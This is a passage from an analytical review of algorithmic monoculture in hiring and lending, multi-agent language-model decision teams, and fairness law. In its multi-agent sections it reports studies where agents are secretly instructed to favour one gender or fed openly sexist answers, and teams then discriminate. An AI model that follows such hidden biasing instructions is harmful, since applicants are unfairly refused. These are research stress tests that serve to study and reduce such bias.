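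Among people who applied to four positions, 10% got no recommendation at all. If each position had independently refused applicants at the average rate of 41.8%, the figure would be about 3%. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% got no recommendation. Only 522 people applied to exactly ten, so this represents about 20 people, but for every number of applications, rejection from every position was significantly more common than in a baseline that used the actual refusal rates of the positions each person chose.

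In a few cases, the cause was that two employers used the same model. The researchers found 42 models that more than one employer used, but few applicants were assessed by the same model twice. More often, different models used the same information about an applicant. Twelve of the games are the same for every position, and pymetrics reuses an applicant's results for 330 days, so someone whose results score well on few models can't try again for most of a year.

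For comparison, Bommasani and colleagues analysed an earlier experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters sent about 83,000 fictitious applications to 108 large US companies. Bommasani's team treated applications with the same name and certain other matching details as coming from one applicant. The share of applicants who heard back from no company was close to what independent decisions would produce (for example, 58.2% after two applications, compared with an expected 57.7%). The team concludes that the extra overlap in the pymetrics data may be distinctive to centralised algorithmic assessment.

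That conclusion is stronger than the comparison supports. Kline and colleagues designed their fictitious applicants to be about equally appealing, so employers had little reason to refuse the same ones. Real applicants differ in ability, and even employers with unrelated screening methods would tend to refuse the same weak ones. A better comparison would follow real people who applied to such employers.

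The researchers also asked whether applying more widely would have helped. They had pymetrics score a random sample of 1,000 applicants with hundreds of its models, and results were available for 939 people and 495 models. Everyone received at least 52 recommendations. But nobody applies to every job, so the researchers then simulated applications only to positions that shared applicants with the ones a person had really applied to. People had to submit 25 applications to bring the share with no recommendation below 0.1%, whereas 10 would have been enough if decisions had been independent. A recommendation would only get them considered by a recruiter.

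The study covers one vendor with an unusual, game-based method, so its figures may not apply to résumé screening. It has no data on who got a job or whether the rejected applicants would have done the work well. About 60% of applicants did not report their race, and the researchers tested only positions where at least 30 applicants reported theirs. They expect this to make their count of adverse impact too low. That is probably true for the number of affected applications, but the rates could be too high or too low if people who report their race differ from those who don't.

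### Which baseline reveals monoculture

The problem with the fictitious applications is part of a wider dispute over what independent decisions would look like. Suppose two firms share nothing, but each has a 60% chance of refusing any applicant in the weaker half of the pool and a 20% chance of refusing anyone else. Each firm refuses 40% overall, so the simple baseline predicts that 16% of applicants will be refused by both. But 20% are, the average of 36% and 4%. The homogenization ratio is 1.25, which could be mistaken for an effect of monoculture but comes entirely from differences between applicants.

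Earlier work had found that language models agree more often than their accuracy alone would predict. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the answers of 72 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions, using a baseline that also accounted for each question's difficulty. The excess agreement shrank sharply, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

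A baseline can also account for too much of the agreement between firms. Jo and colleagues prove that any pattern of agreement looks independent under a sufficiently flexible baseline. In the example with two lenders, a baseline that adjusted for each applicant's score would show no excess overlap, even though both lenders use the same algorithm.

The result also depends on which models the analyst includes. Jo and colleagues trained 57 models to predict people's income. Forty were random forests, which combine many decision trees. When they analysed only the random forests, these did not seem correlated, because the method treated any case that all of them got wrong as a hard case. The correlation appeared once they added other types of model that got some of those cases right. Monoculture is therefore hardest to detect when all the models analysed fail on the same cases. Jo and colleagues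 recommend choosing a baseline on theoretical grounds, including a varied set of models, and checking whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable baselines.

They did not test hiring data, but the lesson applies to the pymetrics study. The excess rejections there could reflect weak applicants or games that penalise the same people for reasons unrelated to the job. Separating the two explanations would require an independent measure of how well people do the work.

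### Whether monoculture excludes more people

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the main objection to monoculture rests on a mistake. Suppose 100 people apply for 90 jobs, one at each of 90 firms. Ten people will end up without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm, though sharing one changes which ten. With a shared algorithm, the first firm hires the top candidate, the second hires the runner-up, and so on, so rejection by one firm doesn't mean rejection by all. Independent evaluations seem to let more people in only if every firm hires anyone above a fixed score, which amounts to assuming that using different algorithms creates more jobs.

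*Monoculture in Matching Markets* (Peng and Garg, 2023) models a large market in which each applicant has a true value that firms see with random error. Firms all see the same score under monoculture, while their errors are independent under polyculture. Each firm sets its cutoff score to fill its places exactly, and applicants take the best offer they get. The cutoff is lower under monoculture because each applicant has only one score and so only one chance to clear it.

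In one simulation, true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, and there are jobs for half the applicants. The cutoff under monoculture is then 0.5, and an applicant's chance of getting a job equals their true value. Someone with a value of 0.9 has a 10% chance of getting no job, and someone with a value of 0.1 has a 10% chance of getting one. The average value of the people hired is 0.67, compared with 0.75 if firms could identify the best half.

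Under polyculture, an applicant needs only one score above the cutoff, so their highest score decides whether they get a job. With many firms, nearly everyone's largest positive error is close to 0.5, so their highest scores rank them in almost the same order as their true values. Firms then hire nearly all of the best half and almost nobody else. This result requires very large errors to be rare. Hedden and Raghavan cite later work by Peng and Garg showing that if such errors are common enough, polyculture with many firms becomes a lottery.

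In this model, successful applicants do better under monoculture because anyone who gets one offer gets an offer from every firm and can take their first choice. A strong applicant therefore has a better chance of getting the job they want most, but also a small risk of getting none. Monoculture also removes the advantage of sending many applications, since all of a person's applications receive the same score. This matters for equity because US students who sent 15 or more college applications through one widely used system were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school.

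The philosopher Kathleen Creel, a critic of monoculture and co-author of the homogenization studies, argues in a manuscript discussed by Hedden and Raghavan that getting past a screening algorithm to a human reader is itself an opportunity. On this view, people whom every algorithm screens out could reasonably reject the system if an easy alternative would exclude fewer people. Hedden and Raghavan accept that an interview gives people practice and encouragement, but they doubt that human consideration is worth much to someone who never learns of it and doesn't get the job. They compare screening to a sports season, in which a team that misses the playoffs still had a chance at the start.

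Another answer is that a single biased algorithm could shut out a whole group, whereas 90 independent algorithms are unlikely to share a bias. Hedden and Raghavan reply that people can miss out under polyculture without ranking last anywhere. A candidate whom every algorithm ranks second gets no job if each ranks a different person first. If nothing is known about the algorithms, a given group is equally likely to be shut out under either system. But if each algorithm is likely to be extremely biased against some group, monoculture is more dangerous. They add that bias in a single shared ranking may be easier to find and correct. Peng and Garg say their results do not address the concern that monoculture could spread racial or socioeconomic bias.

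Critics also worry that the same people will go without work year after year. Hedden and Raghavan respond that any decent algorithm takes account of new qualifications and recent performance, so its ranking will change. They also give an example in which two independent firms reverse their rankings from one year to the next, and the same middle-ranked person misses out both times. The example shows that polyculture doesn't guarantee turnover, but their response is less convincing about how real vendors behave. At pymetrics, an applicant's game results stayed fixed for 330 days, however much the person learned in the meantime. Bommasani and colleagues point out that long unemployment can itself make employers less willing to interview someone.

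The argument from a fixed number of jobs is also weaker for lending. Hedden and Raghavan assume that lenders have a roughly fixed amount to lend. But a lender with enough capital to fund every profitable loan, like the one in the lending example, approves everyone above a fixed cutoff, however many people that is. Monoculture can then increase the number of people excluded. In the two-lender calculation above, sharing an algorithm raised the share of applicants without a loan from 16% to 40%. The same could happen in hiring if firms all pursue the same few candidates and some fail to fill their jobs, which Hedden and Raghavan mention as a small caveat.

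The fixed-number argument also does not determine how exclusion is divided between groups. Under the earlier formula for two lenders, a gap appears when firms' mistakes are more correlated in one group than in another.

### What diverse algorithms can learn

Hedden and Raghavan take more seriously the objection that monoculture wastes information. In both Kleinberg and Raghavan's model and Peng and Garg's, independent evaluators collectively know more about the candidates than one evaluator does. This benefit is smaller in practice because real evaluators are not fully independent. Human recruiters share prejudices, such as a preference for attractive candidates, and algorithms often learn from overlapping data. Firms can also look for their own information when doing so is profitable. Hedden and Raghavan cite a result that, when firms can choose between shared and independent rankings, the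 best possible total value of hires is at most twice what their choices produce.

Monoculture may also make it harder to correct misjudgments about people. If the first few recruiters on a hiring platform scroll past a good candidate, the platform may treat this as a sign of low quality and stop showing the profile. With separate platforms, the candidate would have a chance on each. Hedden and Raghavan study this with a bandit problem, a standard model in which people repeatedly choose between options of unknown value and see only the result of the option they choose. They prove that over a long enough period, if everyone picks whatever looks best so far, relying on a single shared record fails to identify the better of two options more often than keeping several separate records does.

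Firms can't all employ the same person, so hiring forces some exploration even in a monoculture. But when Hedden and Raghavan simulated 200 rounds of hiring from 100 candidates, firms in a polyculture hired better people than firms in an ordinary monoculture and got better information about which candidates were best.

They propose combining the diverse algorithms into one, called an ensemble. They simulated markets with 1,000 candidates in which every firm used the average of all the firms' independent estimates. The ensemble chose the best candidates, followed closely by polyculture, with ordinary monoculture further behind. The ensemble uses all the estimates in every decision, while each firm under polyculture uses only its own. In the repeated-hiring simulation, the ensemble also hired much better candidates than polyculture did and produced about as much information about them.

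An ensemble shows that firms can share an algorithm without losing accuracy. But someone would have to collect every firm's judgments, including its recruiters', which Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge may be impractical. A vendor that sells one ordinary model to many firms creates the weaker kind of monoculture, which does worse than polyculture in their simulations. An ensemble also gives every firm the same ranking, so it doesn't help someone whom the combined score wrongly places near the bottom.

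### Randomizing decisions

Creel's preferred remedy is for each firm to add chance to its screening. Suppose the two lenders that share scores and a cutoff each give a 20% chance of a loan to applicants whose chance of repaying is 0.5. There are 50 such applicants, and if the lenders draw separately, 18 of them (36%) will get at least one offer. If each of those 18 takes one loan, the lenders expect to lose 1.8 between them, compared with a profit of 23 on the loans they already make. The draws have to be separate because if the vendor made one draw per applicant and sent the result to both lenders, only 10 applicants would get an offer and the other 40 would still face two refusals.

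A lottery is harder to justify when the number of places is fixed, because each job it gives to one person is a job someone else doesn't get. A random draw adds no information about an applicant, so it can't improve the choice of candidates as an independent evaluation can. It also gives an advantage to people who can apply more often. A small amount of chance does let firms discover good candidates whom the algorithm has underrated.

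Hedden and Raghavan also question the moral case for lotteries. Jain and colleagues based part of their argument on Broome's view that even a slightly weaker claim deserves some chance. Hedden and Raghavan reply that job candidates have unequal claims, and that fairness may require giving the job to the candidate with the strongest. Even if Broome is right, a system without randomness can be fairer than a badly designed lottery. If two people deserve chances of 90% and 10%, giving the job to the first is closer to what they deserve than tossing a coin. This is a good argument against equal lotteries, but it doesn't apply to a lottery that gives them 90% and 10% chances. It also doesn't address Jain and colleagues' other argument, that a fixed rule makes its mistakes on the same people every time.

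### Training models to fail on different people

A vendor could instead give each client a different model, with the models trained so that they are rarely all wrong about the same person. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) studies how much data this takes. It counts only wrong predictions, so the method is not meant to help someone whom every firm is right to refuse.

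The simplest approach is to train each model on a separate sample. If a model trained on a random sample has a 20% chance of wrongly refusing a particular borrower, three models trained on separate samples all refuse that borrower only 0.8% of the time (0.2³), compared with 20% for three copies of one model. Training three models this way requires three times as much data.

Cohen and colleagues prove that some extra data is unavoidable in the worst case. A rare type of qualified applicant may be missing from the training data by chance. Every model may then reject such applicants, because nothing in the data shows that they are qualified. A sample large enough to contain one of them on average still has a 37% chance of containing none. Cutting that chance to 1% takes about 4.6 times as much data. In general, the amount of data must grow with the logarithm of 1/γ, where γ is the acceptable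 chance that all the models fail on such an applicant.

Some mistakes come from random choices made during training rather than from the sample. For these, the vendor doesn't need more data and can instead train several models on the same data with different random choices. Cohen and colleagues prove that this works for replicable learning algorithms, which usually produce the same model from different samples when the random choices stay the same. Whether such an algorithm makes a mistake about someone depends mainly on the random choices, so each new set gives that person a nearly independent chance of a correct result. The probability that every model is wrong about that person therefore falls exponentially with the number of models. However, replicability is a stricter requirement than this purpose needs, and Cohen and colleagues consider the approach useful only for developers who want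 replicability anyway.

A vendor that cares about the average applicant rather than a guarantee for each one can split its existing data in half and train a model on each half. If the models can represent a perfect rule, the chance that both are wrong about a random person falls faster as the data grow than the worst-case error of a single model trained on all the data. But each client gets a model trained on half the data, which will usually be less accurate than one trained on all of it.

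## When language-model agents decide together

A firm that doesn't want to rely on one algorithm can also bring several into a single decision. Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, can read a loan application written out in words, give an answer with reasons, and respond to another model's reasons. Researchers call a model set up for such a job an agent. In a typical team:

1. Each agent reads the same case and gives an answer and a reason.
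2. Each agent reads the others' answers and reasons, and may change its own answer.
3. The agents repeat step 2 until they all agree or reach a limit on rounds. If they still disagree, a majority vote or one chosen agent settles the case.

Combining agents that discuss a decision differs from combining classifiers whose outputs are fixed. If three classifiers each have an independent 20% chance of wrongly refusing a borrower, a majority vote has a 10.4% chance of doing so. This calculation doesn't work for a discussion, because one agent may persuade the other two, or they may talk it out of a mistake. The result depends on how the agents respond to each other, which testing each agent alone can't reveal.

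### Ten models in teams of three

In *Emergent Bias and Fairness in Multi-Agent Decision Systems*, Madigan, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2025) compared teams of language models with their individual members. Each team had three different models, drawn from a pool of ten from five developers. Twelve teams predicted whether 488 people in the Adult census data earned more than $50,000, and eight teams predicted credit risk for 763 customers of a German bank.

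Each team used two discussion formats. In Memory, every agent saw the discussion so far and suggested refinements. In Collective Refinement, the agents wrote independent drafts before reading one another's. Discussion stopped when all three agents agreed, which almost always happened within five rounds.

The table shows the difference in accuracy between men and women, in percentage points, for three of the income teams.

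| Members, with each one's gap alone | Memory | Collective Refinement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 (10.9), Gemini 2.5 Pro (10.8), Mistral Nemo (11.5) | 13.3 | 13.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (9.5), GPT-4.1 mini (10.8), GPT-4.1 (10.9) | 9.2 | 7.7 |
| GPT-4.1 (10.9), Grok 4 (15.8), Claude Sonnet 4 (8.0) | 8.0 | 9.9 |

The first team had a wider gap than any of its members, and the second had a narrower one. On another measure, the true positive rate, the first team's members had gaps of 7 to 15 points between men and women. The team's gap was only 0.3 points under Memory but 14.7 points under Collective Refinement. So whether the team was fairer than its members depended on the measure and the format.

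Madigan and colleagues then compared every team with each of its members. A change of −3% means the team's gap was 3% smaller than the member's.

| Gap between men and women in | Median change, income | Median change, credit | 95th percentile, income | 95th percentile, credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | −3% | −8% | +38% | +45% |
| True positive rate | −80% | −80% | +63% | +69% |
| False positive rate | −12% | −16% | +221% | +238% |
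| Precision | +6% | +10% | +418% | +170% |

Discussion usually narrowed the gaps, except the gap in precision (the share of positive predictions that are correct). The median reduction was small for most measures, but not for true positive rates. In a few cases a gap became several times wider, and in the most extreme case about ten times wider.

Those extreme figures are less alarming than they look. The third team's precision gap under Memory was 25.6 points, 11 times Grok 4's gap of 2.3, but another member, Claude Sonnet 4, had a gap of 27.7 points when working alone. The team had moved towards its more biased members, not created a new bias. That is still a problem for anyone who could have used Grok 4 instead.

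The samples are also small. If 160 of the 488 people in the income data were women, three more correct answers about women would change the accuracy gap by about 2 points, which is roughly how much the first team exceeded its worst member. Single agents were also told not to give reasons, while team members had to give them, so some of the change may come from reasoning rather than discussion. The study is good evidence that a bank should test the whole team, but weaker evidence about how often discussion makes decisions less fair. Its models date from 2025 or earlier, and it uses only group measures, which do not include demographic parity, so it tests neither demographic parity nor individual fairness.

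### Whether a team absorbs a biased answer

In *Corrupting Ties*, Chataigner, Arzaghi and colleagues (2026) tested how far bias spreads in teams of five agents. All five agents in a team used the same model, from the Qwen or Gemma families. The teams predicted income, reoffending and hospital readmission. The researchers replaced some agents' answers with "true" for every man and "false" for every woman, and added an openly sexist reason. They compared the team's decisions with those it made without the interference.

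The effect depended heavily on who could read whose answers. When every agent read all the others and the team took a majority vote, biased answers from one to three agents changed little. Even with four, the gap in true positive rates grew by at most 25 points. In a chain, where each agent read only the one before and the last agent decided, a single biased answer widened the gap by up to 70 points. Both figures are for Qwen3-8B, the model most susceptible to the bias. In a star-shaped team, a biased answer from the central agent had a much larger effect than one from an agent at the edge.

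Some of the changes did not show up in group averages. In a chain of Gemma-4-12B agents, one biased answer reversed up to 20% of final decisions but barely changed the gap in true positive rates between men and women, because the reversals affected both groups similarly or cancelled out. Reading the agents' reasons would not have reliably revealed the bias either. Some Qwen3-8B agents explicitly rejected reasoning based on gender but still switched to the biased answer, because they treated evidence of a high income as sufficient for men but not for women.

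After the interference, the affected agents went back to answering normally, so the experiment shows only that a full discussion can withstand a biased message. It does not show that the group can outvote a member that stays biased. Bias subtler than an openly sexist remark might also be harder to resist.

Li, Gao and Wang (2026) found in *Aligned Agents, Biased Swarm* that agents amplified bias even when every agent could read the others' reasoning. They gave older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, 70 scenarios that each required a choice among three people of different ages, genders and races. Each agent assigned the three people probabilities that added up to 100%. As agents read earlier agents' reasoning, their preferences became steadily more unequal. Giving the agents different professions or roles did not stop this.

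The two results may differ because the tasks differ. When an agent predicts income, facts in the file can pull it back to its original judgment. Li and colleagues designed their scenarios to force a preference between people, so an agent has little to rely on except what earlier agents wrote. Teams may therefore be most vulnerable when the evidence doesn't favour anyone.

### When several agents are biased

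Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, tested agents that stay biased. The agents predicted whether students would pass a course, and some had secret instructions to favour either women or men in borderline cases. If a predicted pass counts as selection, the study's measure is equivalent to the change in the gap between women's and men's selection rates.

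In the largest system, one agent explains patterns in the data and another predicts the result. A conventional statistical model makes its own prediction, and if the two predictions disagree, a third agent, the judge, decides. The table shows the effect, in percentage points, of instructions to favour women in a dataset of 395 mathematics students.

| Model | Sum of the effects of biasing each agent alone | Effect of biasing all three |
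|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 | 18.8 | 36.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 7.0 | 10.3 |
| Qwen3.6+ | 19.4 | 14.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.4 | 9.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 12.8 | 8.3 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that interaction amplifies bias beyond the sum of the agents' separate biases. These figures clearly support that conclusion only for Gemini 3. The combined effect also exceeded the sum for GPT-5.4, but the excess was small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. For the other three models, the combined effect was smaller than the sum.

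The statistical model cut the effect of a biased prediction agent by 74% on average, compared with a system that had no statistical model or judge. But when every agent was biased, the reduction was only about 30%, because more cases went to a judge that was biased too.

### Unequal scrutiny in a hiring committee

A team of agents can also treat candidates differently without much effect on whom it hires. In *Beyond Outcome Gaps*, Zhao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) built hiring committees from small recent models (GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-3.1-flash-lite and Qwen-3.5-flash). They made 30 versions of each real CV, changing details such as the name, university or a career break but keeping the experience and skills. Three agents screened each candidate and three others made the final decision.

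Hiring rates mostly differed by a few percentage points, but differences in scrutiny were sometimes larger or appeared only in the committee. With GPT-5.4-mini, agents' private notes contained language that the researchers treated as a sign of bias for 94% of candidates with a career break and 32% of those without one. Working alone, the same model requested extra checks on Black and white British candidates at nearly the same rate. In the committee, it requested them for 35.7% of one group and 30.5% of the other.

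The 94% figure probably overstates the problem, because the software scanned the notes for certain words, and an agent can mention a career break only if the CV contains one. But the small hiring gaps are not very reassuring, because in a later experiment the committees hired 92.5% of candidates before any correction, which leaves little room for a gap. A more selective employer might reject candidates because of the same suspicions.

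In that experiment, a general reminder to avoid bias did not reduce the study's overall measure of unfairness. Specific instructions, such as not to treat a career break as a risk without job-related evidence, reduced it by 72% and lowered the hiring rate by only 1.9 points.

### Agents with different ethical frameworks

Agents may disagree about what is fair as well as about the facts. In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility*, Chaki, Gourru and Velcin (2026) had pairs of agents negotiate over intensive-care beds, drugs and nursing time for eight patients. One agent could consult a philosophical text on an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism. Its partner had either no framework or instructions to favour patients who were white, young, male or rich. The study comprised 600 three-round debates, using Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5.

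One measure was the share of the worst-off patient's needs that were met, counting a need as met if the patient received any amount of the resource. When the first agent followed the philosopher John Rawls's theory of justice, which gives priority to the worst-off, its final proposals averaged 67% with a neutral partner and 59% with a biased one. The biased partner's own proposals scored 6%. But they scored 50% when it was paired with an agent that gave extra weight to disadvantaged patients, so the other agent's framework seems to influence it.

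Chaki and colleagues conclude that a joint allocation can be fairer than either agent would have reached alone. But they scored the two agents' final proposals separately, so their main results don't establish this. In the one debate they present in full, the score for the worst-off patient fell from 50% in the first agent's opening proposal to 25% at the end. Both final proposals also used more of one drug than the hospital had.

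They attribute the limits of negotiation to Arrow's impossibility theorem, which the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking. Arrow proved that no such rule can meet three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of two options depends only on how individuals rank those two.
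- No single person's preferences always decide the group's.

Arrow's theorem doesn't support Chaki and colleagues' inference that no form of debate can guarantee a fair outcome. Its conditions concern how a group treats its voters, here the two agents, not how it treats the patients. A hospital could ignore the agents and always choose the allocation that is best for the worst-off patient. That would break Arrow's first condition but guarantee the result Rawls's principle requires. The theorem also takes rankings as fixed, whereas debate is meant to change them. And it doesn't apply to rules that add up or compare the sizes of different people's benefits, as utilitarianism does.

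A cake-cutting example in the same paper offers a simpler explanation. One person enjoys each extra slice more than the last, so a utilitarian would give that person the whole cake. Another gains only from being included, so a follower of Rawls must give that person some. No division satisfies both principles. The goals themselves conflict, as calibration and equal error rates do, so a single decision maker would face the same problem.

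### Newer models and individual fairness

Teams of newer models can also reduce or increase bias, as Madigan and colleagues found, but the effect varies greatly from model to model. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested 14 models individually on pairs of CVs and found that racial and gender bias had reversed between older and newer generations. Only one model favoured names associated with white people. In Zhao and colleagues' committees, all three models likewise hired women slightly more often than men for the two main jobs in the study. An older finding that a team disadvantages women may therefore not hold for a team of current models. Chataigner, Wu and Zhao also used the same model for every agent in a team, which makes shared mistakes more likely, so their experiments don't show whether Madigan's results for mixed teams still hold.

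None of these studies fully measures individual fairness, which would require a measure of how similar two people are and a comparison of their chances. *Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems for Software Engineering* (Yang-Smith, de Souza Santos and Abdellatif, 2026) reviews 18 earlier studies and sorts their measures into four categories, none of which is individual fairness.

Two studies come close to testing individual fairness. Li and colleagues' measure of inequality is proportional to the difference between the highest and lowest of the three people's probabilities. If the three were equally deserving and the team drew its choice using those probabilities, this difference would be the largest violation of individual fairness among them. Zhao and colleagues include a flip rate, the share of matched CV pairs that receive different final decisions. This tests only people at distance 0, and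 a flip may happen by chance. If every version of a CV had the same 92.5% chance of success, two independent runs would still disagree 14% of the time. To test individual fairness, an auditor would have to run each version many times and compare how often the committee hired each one.

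## How audits and laws measure fairness across systems

Legal tests of hiring software mostly compare group averages rather than matched individuals. The best known, the US four-fifths rule, comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and three other federal agencies adopted in 1978. No US employment law sets a metric for how similar two applicants are, so an employer can pass every statistical test while treating two nearly identical applicants in opposite ways.

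### The four-fifths rule

Under the guidelines, as the EEOC (2024) describes them, an auditor calculates a selection rate for each race, sex or ethnic group by dividing the number of people selected by the number who applied, then divides each rate by the highest group's rate. Agencies generally treat a result below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. The ratio in the lending example is 0.57, which would fail this test.

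A low ratio can arise by chance, so auditors also test for statistical significance. Bommasani and colleagues use the standard formula:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂))

s₁ and s₂ are the two selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups together. A z of at least 1.96 means chance alone would produce a gap this large less than about 5% of the time. With selection rates of 70% and 40%, z is 4.3 if each group has 100 applicants, but only 1.3 if each has ten, which is too low for the auditor to rule out chance.

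The four-fifths rule is a loose version of demographic parity, but an employer that fails it hasn't necessarily broken the law. The employer can defend its selection procedure by showing that the procedure predicts job performance. Passing doesn't guarantee safety either, because the guidelines let agencies act on smaller gaps that are both statistically and practically significant. If a company selects 50% of 10,000 men and 45% of 10,000 women, the ratio is 0.9, which passes, but z is about 7, so the gap is statistically significant. The ratio is also not very informative when most people are selected. Selection rates of 98% and 90% pass easily, although one group's refusal rate is five times the other's.

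The guidelines apply the test first to the whole selection process for a job, called the "bottom line". If the final result shows no adverse impact, agencies usually don't examine the separate stages. Courts are stricter, because the Supreme Court held in *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982) that a balanced final result is no defence against claims by Black candidates eliminated by a discriminatory test at an earlier stage.

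### How pooling hides gaps

The result also depends on which decisions the auditor counts together. Suppose a vendor screens applicants for two jobs.

| | Group A selected | Group B selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | 80 of 100 (80%) | 180 of 300 (60%) | 0.75 |
| Analyst | 120 of 300 (40%) | 20 of 100 (20%) | 0.50 |
| Both jobs pooled | 200 of 400 (50%) | 200 of 400 (50%) | 1.00 |

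Group B does much worse in both jobs, but the pooled selection rates are equal because most of B's members applied for the job that was easier to get. Pooling can also create a gap where none exists. If both groups had a 60% selection rate for the driver job and 20% for the analyst job, the pooled rates would be 30% for A and 50% for B.

Bommasani and colleagues therefore recommend testing each position separately. In the pymetrics data, the overall ratio for Black applicants to computing and mathematical jobs was 0.81, which narrowly passed, but 15 of the 48 positions tested failed before the researchers corrected for the number of tests.

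### Federal law after 2025

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bars employment discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Supreme Court ruled in 1971 that it covers disparate impact, meaning harm to a group from a neutral-looking practice, even without proof of intent. Congress wrote that rule into the statute in 1991. A plaintiff must first show that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact. The employer can then defend the practice as a business necessity, and the plaintiff can respond by pointing to a less discriminatory alternative.

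Executive Order 14281, which President Trump signed in April 2025, aims to end the use of disparate-impact liability as far as possible. It led the Justice Department and the EEOC to drop the theory, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests* (2026). In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026) that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they threaten employers with liability for unequal results alone, which pushes them to make decisions by race. The opinion would keep disparate impact only as a way to detect probable intentional discrimination. Employers would need only a rational business reason for a practice, and tests would count as job related unless they were arbitrary.

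The opinion does not change the statute. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability* (2026) advises employers that they can still face disparate-impact claims, because the opinion lacks the force of law. The EEOC has sent its plan to rescind the guidelines to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The National Law Review's summary of the government's regulatory agenda gives January 2027 as the projected effective date. As of December 2026, the four-fifths rule remains in place and private plaintiffs can still sue, but federal agencies are unlikely to enforce it.

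If courts adopt the Justice Department's reading, plaintiffs will find it much harder to win by pointing to an alternative. They would have to prove that the alternative works equally well and costs no more, and they would lose if either point were reasonably debatable. The research on equally accurate models with different gaps would then matter more, because retraining a model is one of the few alternatives that might cost an employer almost nothing.

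### City, state and European rules

New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor reports impact ratios by sex, race and combinations of the two, but the law sets no pass mark. Bommasani and colleagues point out that the city's guidance lets a vendor supply data from many employers for one audit, and that the example in the guidance seems to merge all the data. An audit could therefore follow the guidance and report only the bottom row of the table above.

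Compliance has also been poor. Employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that this has limited the law's effect. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day (Mills, 2026, *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*), but only if someone detects the violation. In December 2025, the state comptroller's office published an audit of the city's enforcement. The city had checked 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while state auditors found at least 17 possible cases at the same companies.

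Some states have acted while the federal government retreats. California's rules on automated hiring decisions took effect in October 2025, and an Illinois law against discriminatory uses of AI in employment followed in January 2026. Mills reports that Connecticut's SB 5, in effect since 1 October 2026, bars employers from using AI as a defence to a discrimination claim.

The European Union's AI Act classifies most systems that screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Providers must manage risks, examine their training data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. Banks that use credit-scoring systems must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights. Under the Act as passed in 2024, these duties were to start on 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 at the latest. The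 duties apply to each system and each company that uses it, and none of them requires anyone to measure how often the same person is refused across a market.

### When a correction may be unlawful

Since 1991, Title VII has explicitly barred employers from using different cutoff scores on employment tests by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, even to close a gap in selection rates. The post-training method described earlier, which sets each group's cutoff to reach a common selection rate, would break this rule if an employer applied it to a hiring test. A lender would face a similar problem under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bars treating applicants differently because of race or sex.

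Discarding a test because of its results can be unlawful too. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven threw out a promotion exam for firefighters after white candidates did better than others. The Supreme Court ruled that this was itself discrimination, because the city lacked a "strong basis in evidence" for believing it would otherwise be liable for disparate impact.

The law is less clear about corrections that a developer makes before anyone applies, such as choosing, from several equally accurate models, the one with the smallest gap. The Court said in *Ricci* that an employer designing a test may consider how to give people of every race a fair opportunity. But the Office of Legal Counsel treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter racial balance. On that view, searching for a less discriminatory model could create liability. There is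 still a good argument for such a search, because every applicant then faces the same model and the same cutoff, and nobody loses a result already earned.

### Mobley v. Workday

The leading case on hiring vendors concerns Workday, which supplies software to more than 11,500 organisations. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's screening tools and received no offers. In July 2024, a federal court in California dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination but allowed the disparate-impact claims to continue, according to Labor and Employment Law Insights. Workday had argued that it was not the applicants' employer, but the court accepted that a vendor could be liable as the agent of the employers that use its software, if the allegations prove true.

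In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin gave preliminary approval for applicants aged 40 and over to join an age discrimination collective action against Workday. She reasoned that they share the question of whether the system has a disparate impact on older applicants, according to Mealey's *Judge Certifies Collective Action In Workday AI Hiring Suit*. In March 2026 Lin rejected Workday's argument that the federal age discrimination law protects only employees, not applicants, from disparate impact, as HR Dive (2026) reported. She also dismissed some claims under California law, but allowed revised California claims to proceed in June, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). The Justice Department's opinion expressly excludes age claims, so it poses little direct threat to this part of the case.

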